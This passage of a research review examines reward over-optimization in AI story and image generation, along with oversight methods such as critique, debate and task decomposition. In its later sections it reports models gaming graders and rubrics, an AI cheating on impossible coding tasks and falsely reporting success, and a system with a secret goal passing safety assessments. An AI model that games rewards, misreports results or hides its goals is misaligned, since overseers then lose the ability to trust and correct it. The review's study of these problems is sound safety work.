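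The reasoning that the model wrote before each story also got worse, although the reward model did not score it. The share of these passages that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

Motwani and colleagues saw similar damage when they trained a small model against a fixed rubric. The model's training score nearly reached the maximum, but its win rate against the untrained model levelled off at roughly 55% to 65%. The trained model repeated phrases more often, and some of its stories contained stray fragments of text. One opening sentence had a run of underscores and symbols where a number of years should have been. Training does nothing to remove such fragments if the judge overlooks them.

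With images, the damage can be visible at a glance. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator on the score from HPS, a predecessor of the HPSv3 judge. The generator learned to produce over-saturated colours, distorted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. The team then collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a structural fault. HPS scored the image without the fault higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and none of the eight existing reward models they tested exceeded 68%. The trained generator still beat the untrained version on a separate benchmark, even for realism. Adding a reward for images without faults raised realism further but lowered the score for beauty.

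### Learning from an expert's criticism

One response to over-optimization is to stop when quality begins to fall, ask an expert what went wrong, and improve the grader before continuing. Ye and Benton tested this in their experiment with 1,000-word stories. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the stories, a second copy of it acted as the proxy grader, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each story it saw, then gave the story a score from 0 to 100.

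Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points, the ceiling in this experiment, and used roughly 150,000 graded stories. When Ye and Benton trained on the unimproved proxy's scores instead, the expert's score rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps. The 8% recovery mentioned earlier comes from this run's best checkpoint and amounts to about 3 of those 39 points.

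They then tried two ways of passing on the expert's judgment. The first left the grader unchanged and gave it better instructions:

1. Collect the expert's critiques of recent stories.
2. Have the expert model write 20 rubrics, each based on ten stories graded by both the expert and the proxy.
3. Test the rubrics on other stories and keep the three that bring the proxy's scores closest to the expert's.
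4. Train for 50 steps on the combined scores from those three.
5. Have the expert grade 100 new stories. If its scores have dropped significantly, return to the first step. Otherwise, train for another 50 steps.

The second method was to fine-tune the grader to write the expert's critiques and scores itself. At fixed intervals, the expert graded new stories from the model in training, and the grader learned from those grades too.

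| What the grader learned from | Stories graded by the expert | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only those used to decide when to stop | 8% |
| Rubrics | About 3,000 | Up to 35% |
| Graded examples in the prompt for each topic | About 5,000 | About 35% |
| Fine-tuning on full criticism, small set | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning on full criticism, large set | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% |

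The rubrics therefore needed about 50 times fewer expert samples than direct training, but almost all the improvement came before the second round of rubrics. Ye and Benton suggest that once a model has trained against a grader, that grader's judgment becomes hard to correct through instructions alone. Fine-tuning needed about 20 times fewer samples than direct training to recover 80% of the gap, and three times fewer to recover all of it.

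These savings would still leave a lot of work for people. If an editor took 20 minutes per story, the 3,000 stories behind the rubrics would take 1,000 hours, the smallest fine-tuning run about 2,500 hours, and full recovery more than 16,000. Most of the expert's work on the rubrics went into choosing between them and checking for over-optimization, so asking for fewer critiques can't save much work.

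The written criticism seems to matter a great deal. Ye and Benton trained another grader on as much data as the largest run, but gave it only the expert's scores. Training against this grader led to over-optimization within 200 steps, and did so again after every update. A grader that learned from the critiques without the scores did as well as one that had both. A critique, like an edit, identifies what is wrong, whereas a score of 62 could reflect a weak ending, a cliché or a confused plot.

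However, the score-only grader also had to produce a number immediately, while the others wrote a critique of the story first. Some of their advantage may come from this extra reasoning. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train a grader to write its own critiques but reward it only for matching the expert's scores.

### Why the proxy and the expert drift apart

Training responds to differences within a group of stories, so a grader can be too generous overall without doing any harm. What matters is the advantage, which is a story's score minus the average for its group. Ye and Benton calculate the correlation between the proxy's advantages and the expert's for stories written to the same prompt, then average it over prompts. Here are two invented groups of four stories:

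| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training: proxy advantage | +10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | |
| Early in training: expert advantage | +5 | +10 | −10 | −5 | .67 |
| Late in training: proxy advantage | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | |
| Late in training: expert advantage | +2 | 0 | −6 | +4 | −.76 |

Early on, the grader mostly rewards the right stories, though it misses the merit of the second one. Later, it gives its highest score to the story the expert likes least.

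The correlation matters because of what a small training step does. If the step changes each story's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage, then:

change in expert score ≈ η × average of (expert advantage × proxy advantage)

Here η is the step size. When the two sets of advantages are positively correlated, this average is positive and the expert's score should rise. When the correlation is negative, training makes the stories worse by the expert's standard.

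Ye and Benton found that the correlation fell during training, and tended to fall faster with graders that were easier to over-optimize. One likely reason is that training removes the differences between stories on which the grader and the expert agree. At first, some stories are incoherent and both mark them down. Once the model stops writing incoherent stories, the remaining differences are smaller and more often disputed. A panel's reliability falls for the same reason when an experimenter removes the best and worst works.

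Another reason is that the model starts to write stories unlike any the grader has learned to judge. Ye and Benton tested this by retraining the story model from scratch with graders saved at different stages. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained model's stories. After several hundred training steps, the graders that had also learned from later stories agreed with the expert better. Training with these later graders recovered the whole gap, but training with the first grader, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, did not. Expert feedback collected before training therefore cannot fully replace feedback collected during it.

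A positive correlation does not guarantee improvement. The formula usually predicted that the expert's score would rise, even when it was falling. Ye and Benton suggest this happens because quality can collapse much more suddenly than it improves. In one run, the expert's score dropped sharply when stories became extremely long and switched between languages. An experimenter can use the correlation to choose between similar graders, but needs fresh expert verdicts to decide when to stop training.

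### When the expert is also a proxy

The expert model's instructions specified a particular taste, including a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophising. When the expert repeatedly graded the same story, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. No human readers confirmed that the 39-point improvement had produced better stories.

There is also evidence that the model could game the expert's score. When Ye and Benton kept training directly on it, the model fell into mode collapse, writing much the same story again and again. They stopped the run by hand, based on how far the collapse had gone, and used the expert's score at that point as the ceiling. If the score had captured everything they wanted from the stories, they could have used it to decide when to stop.

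The percentages have this problem too. Recovering 100% of the gap means matching a score at a cut-off the researchers chose, and an earlier or later cut-off might have changed every figure in the table. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They report similar broad trends in a second setting, where models planned research.

Human experts can set the standard instead, but they usually provide less data. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories judged by professional screenwriters. Because professional judgments were expensive, they added pairs on which several AI models agreed. Their reward model agreed with human judgments 68% of the time, and they used it to train a story-writing model. Disagreement on about a third of pairs leaves many errors that the story-writing model could learn to exploit.

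### A model that judges its own stories

Motwani and colleagues tried to do without an expert during training. They relied on the idea that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. They define the generation–verification gap as follows:

gap = expected quality of the story a model picks from N of its own − expected quality of a single story

If the gap is positive, the model can choose better stories than it usually writes, and training can reward it for writing stories more like the ones it chooses.

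For two stories, they show that the gap is the average difference in quality multiplied by how far the judge's accuracy exceeds chance. If two stories typically differ by 10 points and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, using the judge's choice raises quality by an average of 10 × (.70 − .50), or 2 points. Improvement can therefore end in three ways. The model's stories may become equally good or equally bad, the judge may no longer be able to tell which is better, or the model may learn to write worse stories that the judge prefers. In the last case, the gap is negative and training lowers quality.

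To measure the gap, the team had small Qwen models compare their own stories and choose the best. GPT-5.2 then compared each chosen story with others written by the same model. The chosen stories won more than half the time even when the model had only two to choose from, and they won more often when it had more. But the experiment used GPT-5.2's judgments as the measure of quality. If GPT-5.2 and the Qwen models both overrate polished prose, choosing the more polished story would count as choosing the better one.

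The team used a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The model in training wrote eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compared every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. The eight rewards therefore always average one half, so the model cannot raise them all at once by finding a feature the judge is biased towards. It can still exploit that bias when only some of the eight stories have the feature.

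The team also added criteria during training, starting with whether a story followed its prompt and introducing another every 100 steps until there were 13. The newest criterion always counted for half the reward, and the earlier ones shared the other half. The team chose 100 steps because of a separate test in which models trained on one criterion for 200 steps. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

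With the full method, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators then compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. They agreed moderately well (kappa = .55). This is better evidence than an AI judge's approval, but it only shows that a small model improved on its own earlier writing. When GPT-5.2 was the judge, the trained 4-billion-parameter model still lost 72% of its comparisons with a 14-billion-parameter model that hadn't had this training.

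The human annotators did not compare training methods, so the evidence about which part of the training helped comes from AI judges. On one benchmark, training with a fixed rubric and ordinary scores produced a win rate of 57.5% against the untrained model. Switching to comparisons raised this to 69.6%, and introducing the criteria gradually raised it to 73.9%. Three random orders for the criteria did as well or better, which suggests the order was unimportant. The size of the improvement also varied by judge. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons, yet gave them slightly lower rubric scores than the untrained model's (40.0 against 40.8).

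### Winning on the rubric and losing overall

A better grader does not solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. They trained a model on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. During training, a weak or a strong AI grader decided which criteria an answer met. Three leading AI models later checked those decisions.

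In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong grader. The weak grader often gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion. A story grader could make the same mistake by crediting any surprise ending when the rubric requires one that the opening prepares for.

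Even with the strong grader, the trained model's medical answers improved mainly by the rubric's standard. The three leading models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

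Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting explains this result. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong, and the same is true of fiction. A model rewarded for sensory detail, subtext and a memorable ending could put all three into every scene and make the story exhausting. The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The judges without a rubric were also AI models, so the experiment does not show what doctors would have preferred. For creative work, experimenters should have people choose between whole stories without seeing the rubric, and treat rubric scores rising while approval falls as a reason to stop training.

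### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues tried to add the missing prohibitions as the model revealed them. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent stories along with their scores and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. It could propose one new penalty at a time. A second model checked every new story against the current list, and the reward became:

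reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The system dropped a penalty when the model stopped triggering it.

Over 200 steps, GLM 5.2 proposed penalties for 15 bad habits in the stories. By step 10 these included circular dialogue that only sounded profound. Penalties for garbled fragments, excessive length and plots in which powers grew to a cosmic scale followed, and later ones covered sceptics who changed their minds at once and epilogues that went on too long. Training with the penalties ended with a benchmark score of 60.5, compared with 54.8 for training on the reward model alone, although the reward model's own score was lower. GLM 5.2 also graded the benchmark, so some of the improvement may be specific to how it judges stories. The team checked its counselling results with two other AI judges but reports no such check for the stories.

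For counselling, the team tried the seemingly simpler remedy of teaching the reward model about the habits and training again. They added about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing these faults. The new reward model was no more accurate on ordinary test pairs, and training against it still led to over-optimization, mostly through different habits. Fixing known faults is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against. To test that, an experimenter needs to train a model against the new judge and read the model's output.

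### Why the stories come out alike

Mode collapse can occur even if every verdict is reasonable. Suppose one model writes the same excellent story about a lighthouse keeper for 100 different readers, and each reader gives it 90 out of 100. Another model writes 100 different stories that average 85. Scoring the stories separately favors the first model, because no single reader can see the repetition. Training on these scores also fails to penalize repetition. A model gets the highest average by writing only the highest-scoring story for each prompt, and writing a slightly different story that scores 89 would lower that average.

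Comparing stories in pairs doesn't remove this problem. If both stories are about lighthouse keepers, the judge still has to pick one, and the model still gets a reward. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* criticises existing benchmarks for considering works in isolation. It also objects that most research on "preference learning" predicts what is popular with a crowd and ignores differences between individuals. The Vienna study of taste in art showed that those differences can be larger than what people have in common. A reward based on average preferences therefore removes variety that many readers would value.

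People's preference for familiar text adds to the pressure. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues, known as typicality bias. Annotators tended to prefer the answer that a base model, trained only to predict text, was more likely to write, even when the answers were equally correct. A reward model that predicted these annotators' preferences perfectly would reproduce the bias, so making the reward model more accurate cannot remove it.

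Suppose that two openings are equally good, but a base model writes one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If readers' preference for the familiar adds a tenth of the original log-odds at each training step, the model will write the more common opening 88% of the time after 40 steps. More data about readers' preferences would measure this bias more precisely but would not remove it.

Other research points to preference training as a cause of less varied output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that models' outputs stayed varied after the models learned from examples but narrowed when they learned from preferences. For 40% to 79% of the questions on a truthfulness test, the trained models' answers all meant the same thing. That may be desirable when a question has one correct answer, but a request for a story has no single correct response.

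Training examples can also narrow a model's writing. According to the same paper, Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. But narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the writing they are meant to match, and that further training on examples can correct either too much or too little variety.

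To detect sameness, an experimenter has to compare works with one another. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) did this with a test that asks for unrelated words. On average, each model's ten favourite words made up 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the favourites in all three model families tested. For stories, the experimenter could generate 20 for each of several prompts before and after training, then count repeated names, settings and kinds of ending. Human writers should answer the same prompts, since they will also repeat one another to some extent. Having a few experts read ten of a model's stories in one sitting and describe what recurs would also help.

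Motwani and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next words. Their method preserved 93% of the original entropy, compared with 73% for training on a fixed rubric. But high entropy doesn't guarantee varied stories, because a model can tell the same story about a lighthouse in many different words.

Developers can reward variety directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that favour good but rare answers, or give extra credit for novelty and surprise. But it is hard to decide how much quality to give up for variety. When Motwani and colleagues added a bonus for stories unlike the others in their group, the win rate on one benchmark fell from 73.9% to 60.0%, while the score on another rose from 80.9 to 82.2. Neither benchmark measured how much the model repeated itself across prompts, so the results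 don't show whether the extra variety was worth having.

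## Helping weaker judges reach expert verdicts

Training a model on expert criticism can take thousands of expert verdicts. General readers are much easier to recruit, but they often disagree with experts about which stories are better. If an AI system could help them judge as experts do, they could supply much of the feedback. Oversight researchers have tried three kinds of help: written criticism, debate between two advisers, and splitting a judgment into smaller parts.

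Two of the stories about Marta illustrate all three. In the hollow one, golden light spills across the table while mother and son sit in silence. In the stronger one, Marta cuts up meat for her dead husband and her son eats it. Suppose that neither story has mistakes, and that a panel of editors prefers the second while a general reader prefers the first because it flows. General readers often praised flow in the study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon.

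### Criticism

A critic model reads both stories and comments on each. It might write that the golden light in one story would fit a story about any sad family, and that the son in the other eats the meat because he understands whom it was for. The reader checks the comments against the stories and then chooses between them. This can help if a comment is easier to check than to think of.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on summaries of short stories, encyclopedia entries and news articles. Paid evaluators listed the faults in each summary, either alone or with up to eight criticisms from a model. Some summaries contained a fault that the writer had tried to hide. In one story, for example, the narrator finds a coworker dead at a golf course, but the misleading summary had the coworker hiding in the woods to urinate.

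Evaluators found the hidden fault 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms. They didn't seem to accept the criticisms blindly. The summary's writer considered 71% of the faults they listed with the criticisms valid, compared with 73% when they worked alone. The criticisms also lowered their average rating for summaries written by the model from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

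The model dates from 2022 and wrote less helpful criticisms than people did, so a current model would probably help more. But a better model would not change how the task differed from judging fiction. Most of the criticisms concerned something the summary had left out, which an evaluator could check against the original text. A reader judging a story has no such text to check whether golden light is a cliché. The model had also learned from criticisms by the same group of evaluators, so it mainly helped them to be more careful. A general reader may need to hear about faults they would miss even when reading carefully.

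Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task closer to choosing between stories. They asked one person to choose the better of two summaries and compared that choice with the majority verdict of five unaided people. Criticisms written by people improved the choices significantly. Criticisms written by the model produced a small improvement that could have been noise, and the team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labeling. Criticisms were also no easier to judge than summaries. Evaluators agreed about 75% of the time on which of two criticisms was more helpful, and about as often on which of two summaries was better.

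Models may also detect faults that they do not put into words. When Saunders and colleagues used a model to choose between two of its own summaries, the choices were better when based on its estimates of whether each summary had a fault than when based on the critiques it wrote. A model that critiques fiction could have the same limitation, preferring the right story but giving unpersuasive reasons.

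The opposite worry is that a persuasive critic will impose its own taste. Saunders and colleagues warn that when people's preferences differ, every work may be open to criticism, and that a misleading criticism of good work can look like a fair criticism of bad work. A critic could complain that Marta's story never explains why the son came to dinner, and an inexperienced reader might not know whether that is a fault. A critic that disliked overwrought writing, as the expert model in Ye and Benton's experiment did, could teach readers to reject ornate prose. If the expert panel also disliked ornate prose, the readers would agree with it more often even though they had learned only one rule.

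### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different stories, and the reader picks a winner. The first might argue that the golden light conveys grief gently. The second could reply that neither character does anything in that light, whereas the son's meal changes what the place at the table means. Debate should help if exposing a bad argument is easier than defending it.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people judge debates about hard reading-comprehension questions. The judge could not read the passage. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

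Skilled human debaters led judges to the right answer more often than AI debaters did, but skilled human consultants did so less often than AI consultants. In the human debates, 46% of judges' errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, which more skill should reduce. In the human consultancies, 52% came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence, which more skill should make worse.

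In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about short stories. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help and 88% after reading a debate, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models.

These debates were about facts in a story, not its quality. A debater can use one quotation to settle whether Marta's husband is dead. The judges also did badly without help because they had not seen the text, whereas someone choosing between two stories has read both. A debater could still point out something the reader missed, such as the link between the meat and the husband's last year. But if the reader noticed the link and was unmoved, quoting the line again will probably not help.

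Even on factual questions, the advantage of debate depends on the adviser it is compared with. An adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to improve on, and real AI systems are usually right more often. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues that let the adviser defend whichever answer it chose. With weaker AI models as judges, debate had no consistent overall advantage. It raised accuracy when the adviser chose the wrong answer and lowered it when the adviser chose the right one.

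### Splitting the work into parts

An experimenter could split the question of which story is better into smaller ones, such as whether anyone in the story does something that matters, whether any sentence could be cut without loss, and whether the last line depends on an earlier one. A reader would answer each question separately, and the experimenter would combine the answers. For a novel, each reader could take a different chapter.

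Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used this approach to train GPT-3 to summarise novels. The procedure was:

1. Cut the book into short sections and have the model summarise each one.
2. Join several of those summaries and have the model summarise them together.
3. Repeat until one summary covers the whole book.
4. At each level, have people compare summaries using only the text that the model had in front of it.

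People could give feedback without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much for each piece of data. Two people then read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score that some human summaries also received, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Current models do not have GPT-3's limit of about 1,500 words at a time, but the problems with judging a book in pieces remain.

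One problem is that a passage can be misread without its context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model summarized this as a proposal of marriage, but the rest of the chapter shows that it was an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues also note that a growing love or resentment may consist of details too small to appear in any chapter summary. Scores for whole books were lower than scores for any separate step because errors accumulated. A story's quality may be just as hard to judge from its parts, since the son's meal means little to a reader who has not seen Marta prepare it.

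The parts may also need as much judgment as the whole. Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting a fuzzy task is useful only if each part is easier to judge correctly, and that nobody knows how often this is true of the research tasks they study. The evidence from fiction gives no sign that smaller questions are easier. Experts agreed no better on the 14 yes-or-no questions in *Art or Artifice?* than experts in the imitation study did when choosing the better of two excerpts, though this comparison is rough because the texts differed.

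Combining the answers is also difficult. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues also show mathematically that each extra check adds another chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim. If a good story must pass ten checks, and readers judge each one correctly 95% of the time, it will pass all ten only about 60% of the time (.95¹⁰).

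The experimenter could count passes instead of requiring all ten, but would then have to decide how much each question matters. The halo effect could also cause related errors on several questions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a person can verify a claim through small checks, but their proof covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and "this story is better" may not be one.

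### First impressions and deference

Help can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. The second study in *Confirmation bias* had 106 freelancers each answer 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always correct, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This is confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what they already believe.

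Half the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. They averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 74% for those without the list and 75% for GPT-4. Ten other people who used no AI also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than everyone in the main experiment, though two others scored below 60%.

Something similar could happen with fiction. A reader who learns that the critic finds the golden-light story lyrical may reread it looking for lyricism, and will probably find some. Hearing the case for both sides may offer some protection against this. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, 96 of the 192 participants read arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the AI. Overall, they were no more accurate than the other participants, but they were right more often when the AI's original answer was wrong. The researchers had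 not planned that analysis, so the finding needs to be tested again.

An experimenter could also have readers choose a story before they see any criticism. This records their own opinion, but they may then defend it. The experimenter can find out which order works better by randomly assigning readers to choose before or after the criticism.

Readers may also improve simply by copying the AI. Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, used the place of publication as the standard for ranking 90 poems. Claude 3 Opus's ranking correlated with that standard at .87, while the best result from non-experts was .38. The model may have seen some of the published poems in training. Still, if a critic is that much closer to the standard than its readers, they could look like far better judges by copying its choices, without supervising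 it.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI assistance brings general readers' judgments of literary quality closer to experts'. Tests with pictures or interface designs may exist, but the oversight experiments described here used questions with correct answers, or summaries that people could check against a text.

Some recent work comes close. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) tested how well models give feedback on deliberately damaged short stories, but not how that feedback affected readers' judgment. In *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), three AI writers criticised one another's science-fiction stories and then revised their own separately. GPT-4o scored the results at about 4 out of 5, compared with about 3.5 for stories by a single AI writer and 3.7 for stories written through debate. The criticism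 was used to help models write rather than to help people judge. Criticism did improve judgment in Ye and Benton's experiment, where the judge was also a model.

The missing experiment could work like this:

1. Collect 300 pairs of short stories and have six experts choose the better story in each pair, working alone. At the $7.50 per comparison that experts received in the imitation study, this would cost $13,500.
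2. Randomly assign 120 general readers to judge 20 pairs each, half of them unaided and half with a model's criticism of both stories. Each pair then gets four verdicts from each group.
3. As when checking an AI judge, measure how often each held-out expert matches the majority of the other five.
4. Calculate how often the readers in each group agree with the same majorities.

Suppose that unaided readers match the expert majority on 56% of pairs, aided readers on 64% and the held-out experts on 76%. The performance gap recovered is then:

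(64 − 56) / (76 − 56) = 8 / 20 = 40%

If the experimenter wrongly set the ceiling at 100%, the result would be 8 / 44, or 18%. That would penalise the readers for failing to agree with the experts more often than the experts agree with one another.

As with AI judges, the maximum score is higher than a typical person's. If each expert has an 80% chance of choosing the story that most experts would prefer, one expert will match the majority of five others about 77% of the time. Someone who always chose the story that most experts prefer would match it 94% of the time. A method could therefore recover more than 100% of the gap. For the same reason, an experimenter who combines the votes of five aided readers should compare the result with the combined votes of five experts, not with a single expert.

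The 40% is also uncertain. Even if every verdict were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 56%. The true interval is probably wider, because the same people judge many pairs and several people judge each pair.

The experiment also needs a control in which the critic argues for the worse story. Suppose that the critic's own preference matches the expert majority on 75% of pairs. Two very different groups of readers could then both reach 64% overall:

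| What the critic argues for | Readers who follow the critic | Readers who weigh its arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The story most experts prefer | 72% match the experts | 68% match the experts |
| The other story | 40% | 52% |
| Its own preference, right 75% of the time | 64% | 64% |

The bottom row is a weighted average of the two above it. The first group's average is .75 × 72 + .25 × 40 = 64. Good arguments raise this group's score 16 points above the unaided 56%, and bad arguments lower it by 16, so these readers are only being persuaded. The second group gains 12 points from good arguments and loses only 4 to bad ones, so these readers can partly tell good arguments from bad. Without the control, we could not distinguish the two groups.

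For a random selection of story pairs, the experimenter tells the critic which story to defend. All readers are warned that the critic may be wrong. A model may argue less convincingly for a story it was assigned than for one it mistakenly prefers, so the experimenter should also look separately at pairs where the critic's own preference was wrong.

Another group of readers should see the critic's choice without its reasons. If they do as well as readers who see the full criticism, the reasons add nothing. In this example, readers who copied the critic every time would score 75% and recover 95% of the gap, so recovering most of the gap does not by itself show that readers judged the stories.

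Pairs that split the experts three to three can show whether the critic is steering readers towards the stories it rates higher. If unaided readers divide about equally on those pairs but 80% of aided readers choose the story the critic rates higher, the critic has created a consensus that the experts do not share. The experimenter can also have the aided readers judge new pairs afterwards without help. If they still match the experts more often than the unaided group does, they have learned something about judging stories, though it may be only a simple rule, such as distrusting descriptions of golden light.

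## What results on creative work show about other unverifiable work

If someone ran the missing experiment and found that criticism from a model brought general readers' judgments much closer to editors', a developer might want to use the same kind of criticism to supervise AI research. Whether that makes sense depends on how much judging a story has in common with judging research. Ye and Benton describe story writing as decidedly difficult to verify, while Bowkis and colleagues class writing as easy to supervise. Both can be right, because people can judge many things that no program can check. But if writing is easy to supervise, it may be a poor test of oversight.

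### Whether writing is too easy

Bowkis and colleagues argue that models' skill at writing does not support the hope that training on tasks people can judge will generalise to tasks they misjudge. Nobody can check a story mechanically, but people can tell good writing from bad reliably enough to train a model on it, and that training is enough to explain the skill. The skill is therefore no evidence that a model could estimate whether another AI system is safe, a task on which people might reward convincing mistakes.

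The same objection applies to oversight experiments on writing. If people already judge writing well, a method for helping them has little to correct, and we would learn almost nothing from its success about work that a whole panel of reviewers could misjudge.

One reply comes from the same paper, which recommends practising on tasks that specialists find easy to supervise and other people find hard. Judging literary writing could be such a task, even if judging most writing is not. Nearly anyone can tell whether an email is clear, but fewer people can tell whether a story's last line is moving or only sounds moving.

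The reply holds only if general readers differ systematically from experts, and the evidence for that is mixed. They did differ systematically in two cases. In the imitation study, experts mostly rejected the prompted models' excerpts, while general readers slightly preferred them. Students' ratings of science-fiction haiku also had little in common with the poets' ratings.

Other results support the objection. Students' judgments were much closer to those of published writers when the works were ten-minute stories, and gifted teenagers' judgments were closer still. Experts and general readers both preferred the fine-tuned models' prose. Creative work is therefore a useful test for some sets of works and too easy for others. The reply also depends on experts finding the task easy. This is doubtful when two experts disagree about roughly a quarter of pairs, as they did on the prompted excerpts.

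Another difficulty with the reply is that a reader's preference for flowing prose is a mistake only if the experts' standard is right. An experimenter can still test whether a method conveys that standard to people who do not share it, but research supervisors also need to find out whether a claim is true.

### Differences that decide whether a result carries over

| | Story | Ordinary research finding | Assessment of whether an AI system is safe |
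|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a hidden fact? | About details such as who died, but perhaps not about quality | Yes | Yes, the system either has a secret goal or does not |
| Does time reveal errors? | Reputations change, but so does taste | Often, when other people build on the finding | Perhaps only after someone has deployed the system |
| What does an error cost? | A dull story | Money and months of work | Possibly a catastrophe |
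| Do experts share a bias? | Probably, if they trained in similar programmes | Sometimes for decades | Probably, and AI reviewers may share one too |
| Does the maker gain by misleading? | Less, because pleasing the reader is much of the aim | Yes, if a false result wins approval | Yes, and a system with a secret goal would gain most |

Whether there is a hidden fact to find matters most for debate, because an honest debater has an advantage when the truth leaves evidence that an opponent cannot explain away. If no fact decides which of two stories is better, neither side has that advantage, so debate could fail on stories and still work on research. Criticism could instead work on stories and fail on research, since a critic might teach readers to share an editor's dislike of golden light in stories without making them better at finding a false assumption. Stories with planted flaws are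 closer to research because they give the reader something definite to find.

Misleading work is a greater danger in research than in creative work because a research result can look right and be wrong, like the faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval produces such results even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone, because it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

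An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A model's research contains ten obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and ten subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, leaving one obvious error and nine subtle ones. This halves the total, but reviewers now catch only 18% of the errors instead of 50%, and the number they miss falls from ten to about eight.

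The remaining errors may also differ from those humans make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that tests whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goal, but gives the test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to that model. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. They also cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. A model rarely has anything comparable to lie about when it writes a story.

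A method has to be more reliable when its errors would do more harm. Suppose a method brings readers' judgments close to experts' on most stories but fails badly on one in fifty. A publisher could still use it, but it would not be good enough for deciding whether to deploy a dangerous system, because it might fail on that system. Such rare failures are hard to see in an average such as the performance gap recovered, so experimenters who want to draw lessons for safety should also report the worst cases and how confident the judges were about them.

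### Combining many pieces of evidence

A reader can take in a whole short story at once, but a safety assessment may combine dozens of studies, and its conclusion can depend heavily on an assumption they share.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an even chance that an AI system has a secret goal, then reads ten studies with reassuring results. Each study had an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the system has no such goal, and a 40% chance if it does. If the studies are independent, the chance of a secret goal falls to about 0.1%:

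.4¹⁰ / (.4¹⁰ + .8¹⁰) ≈ .001

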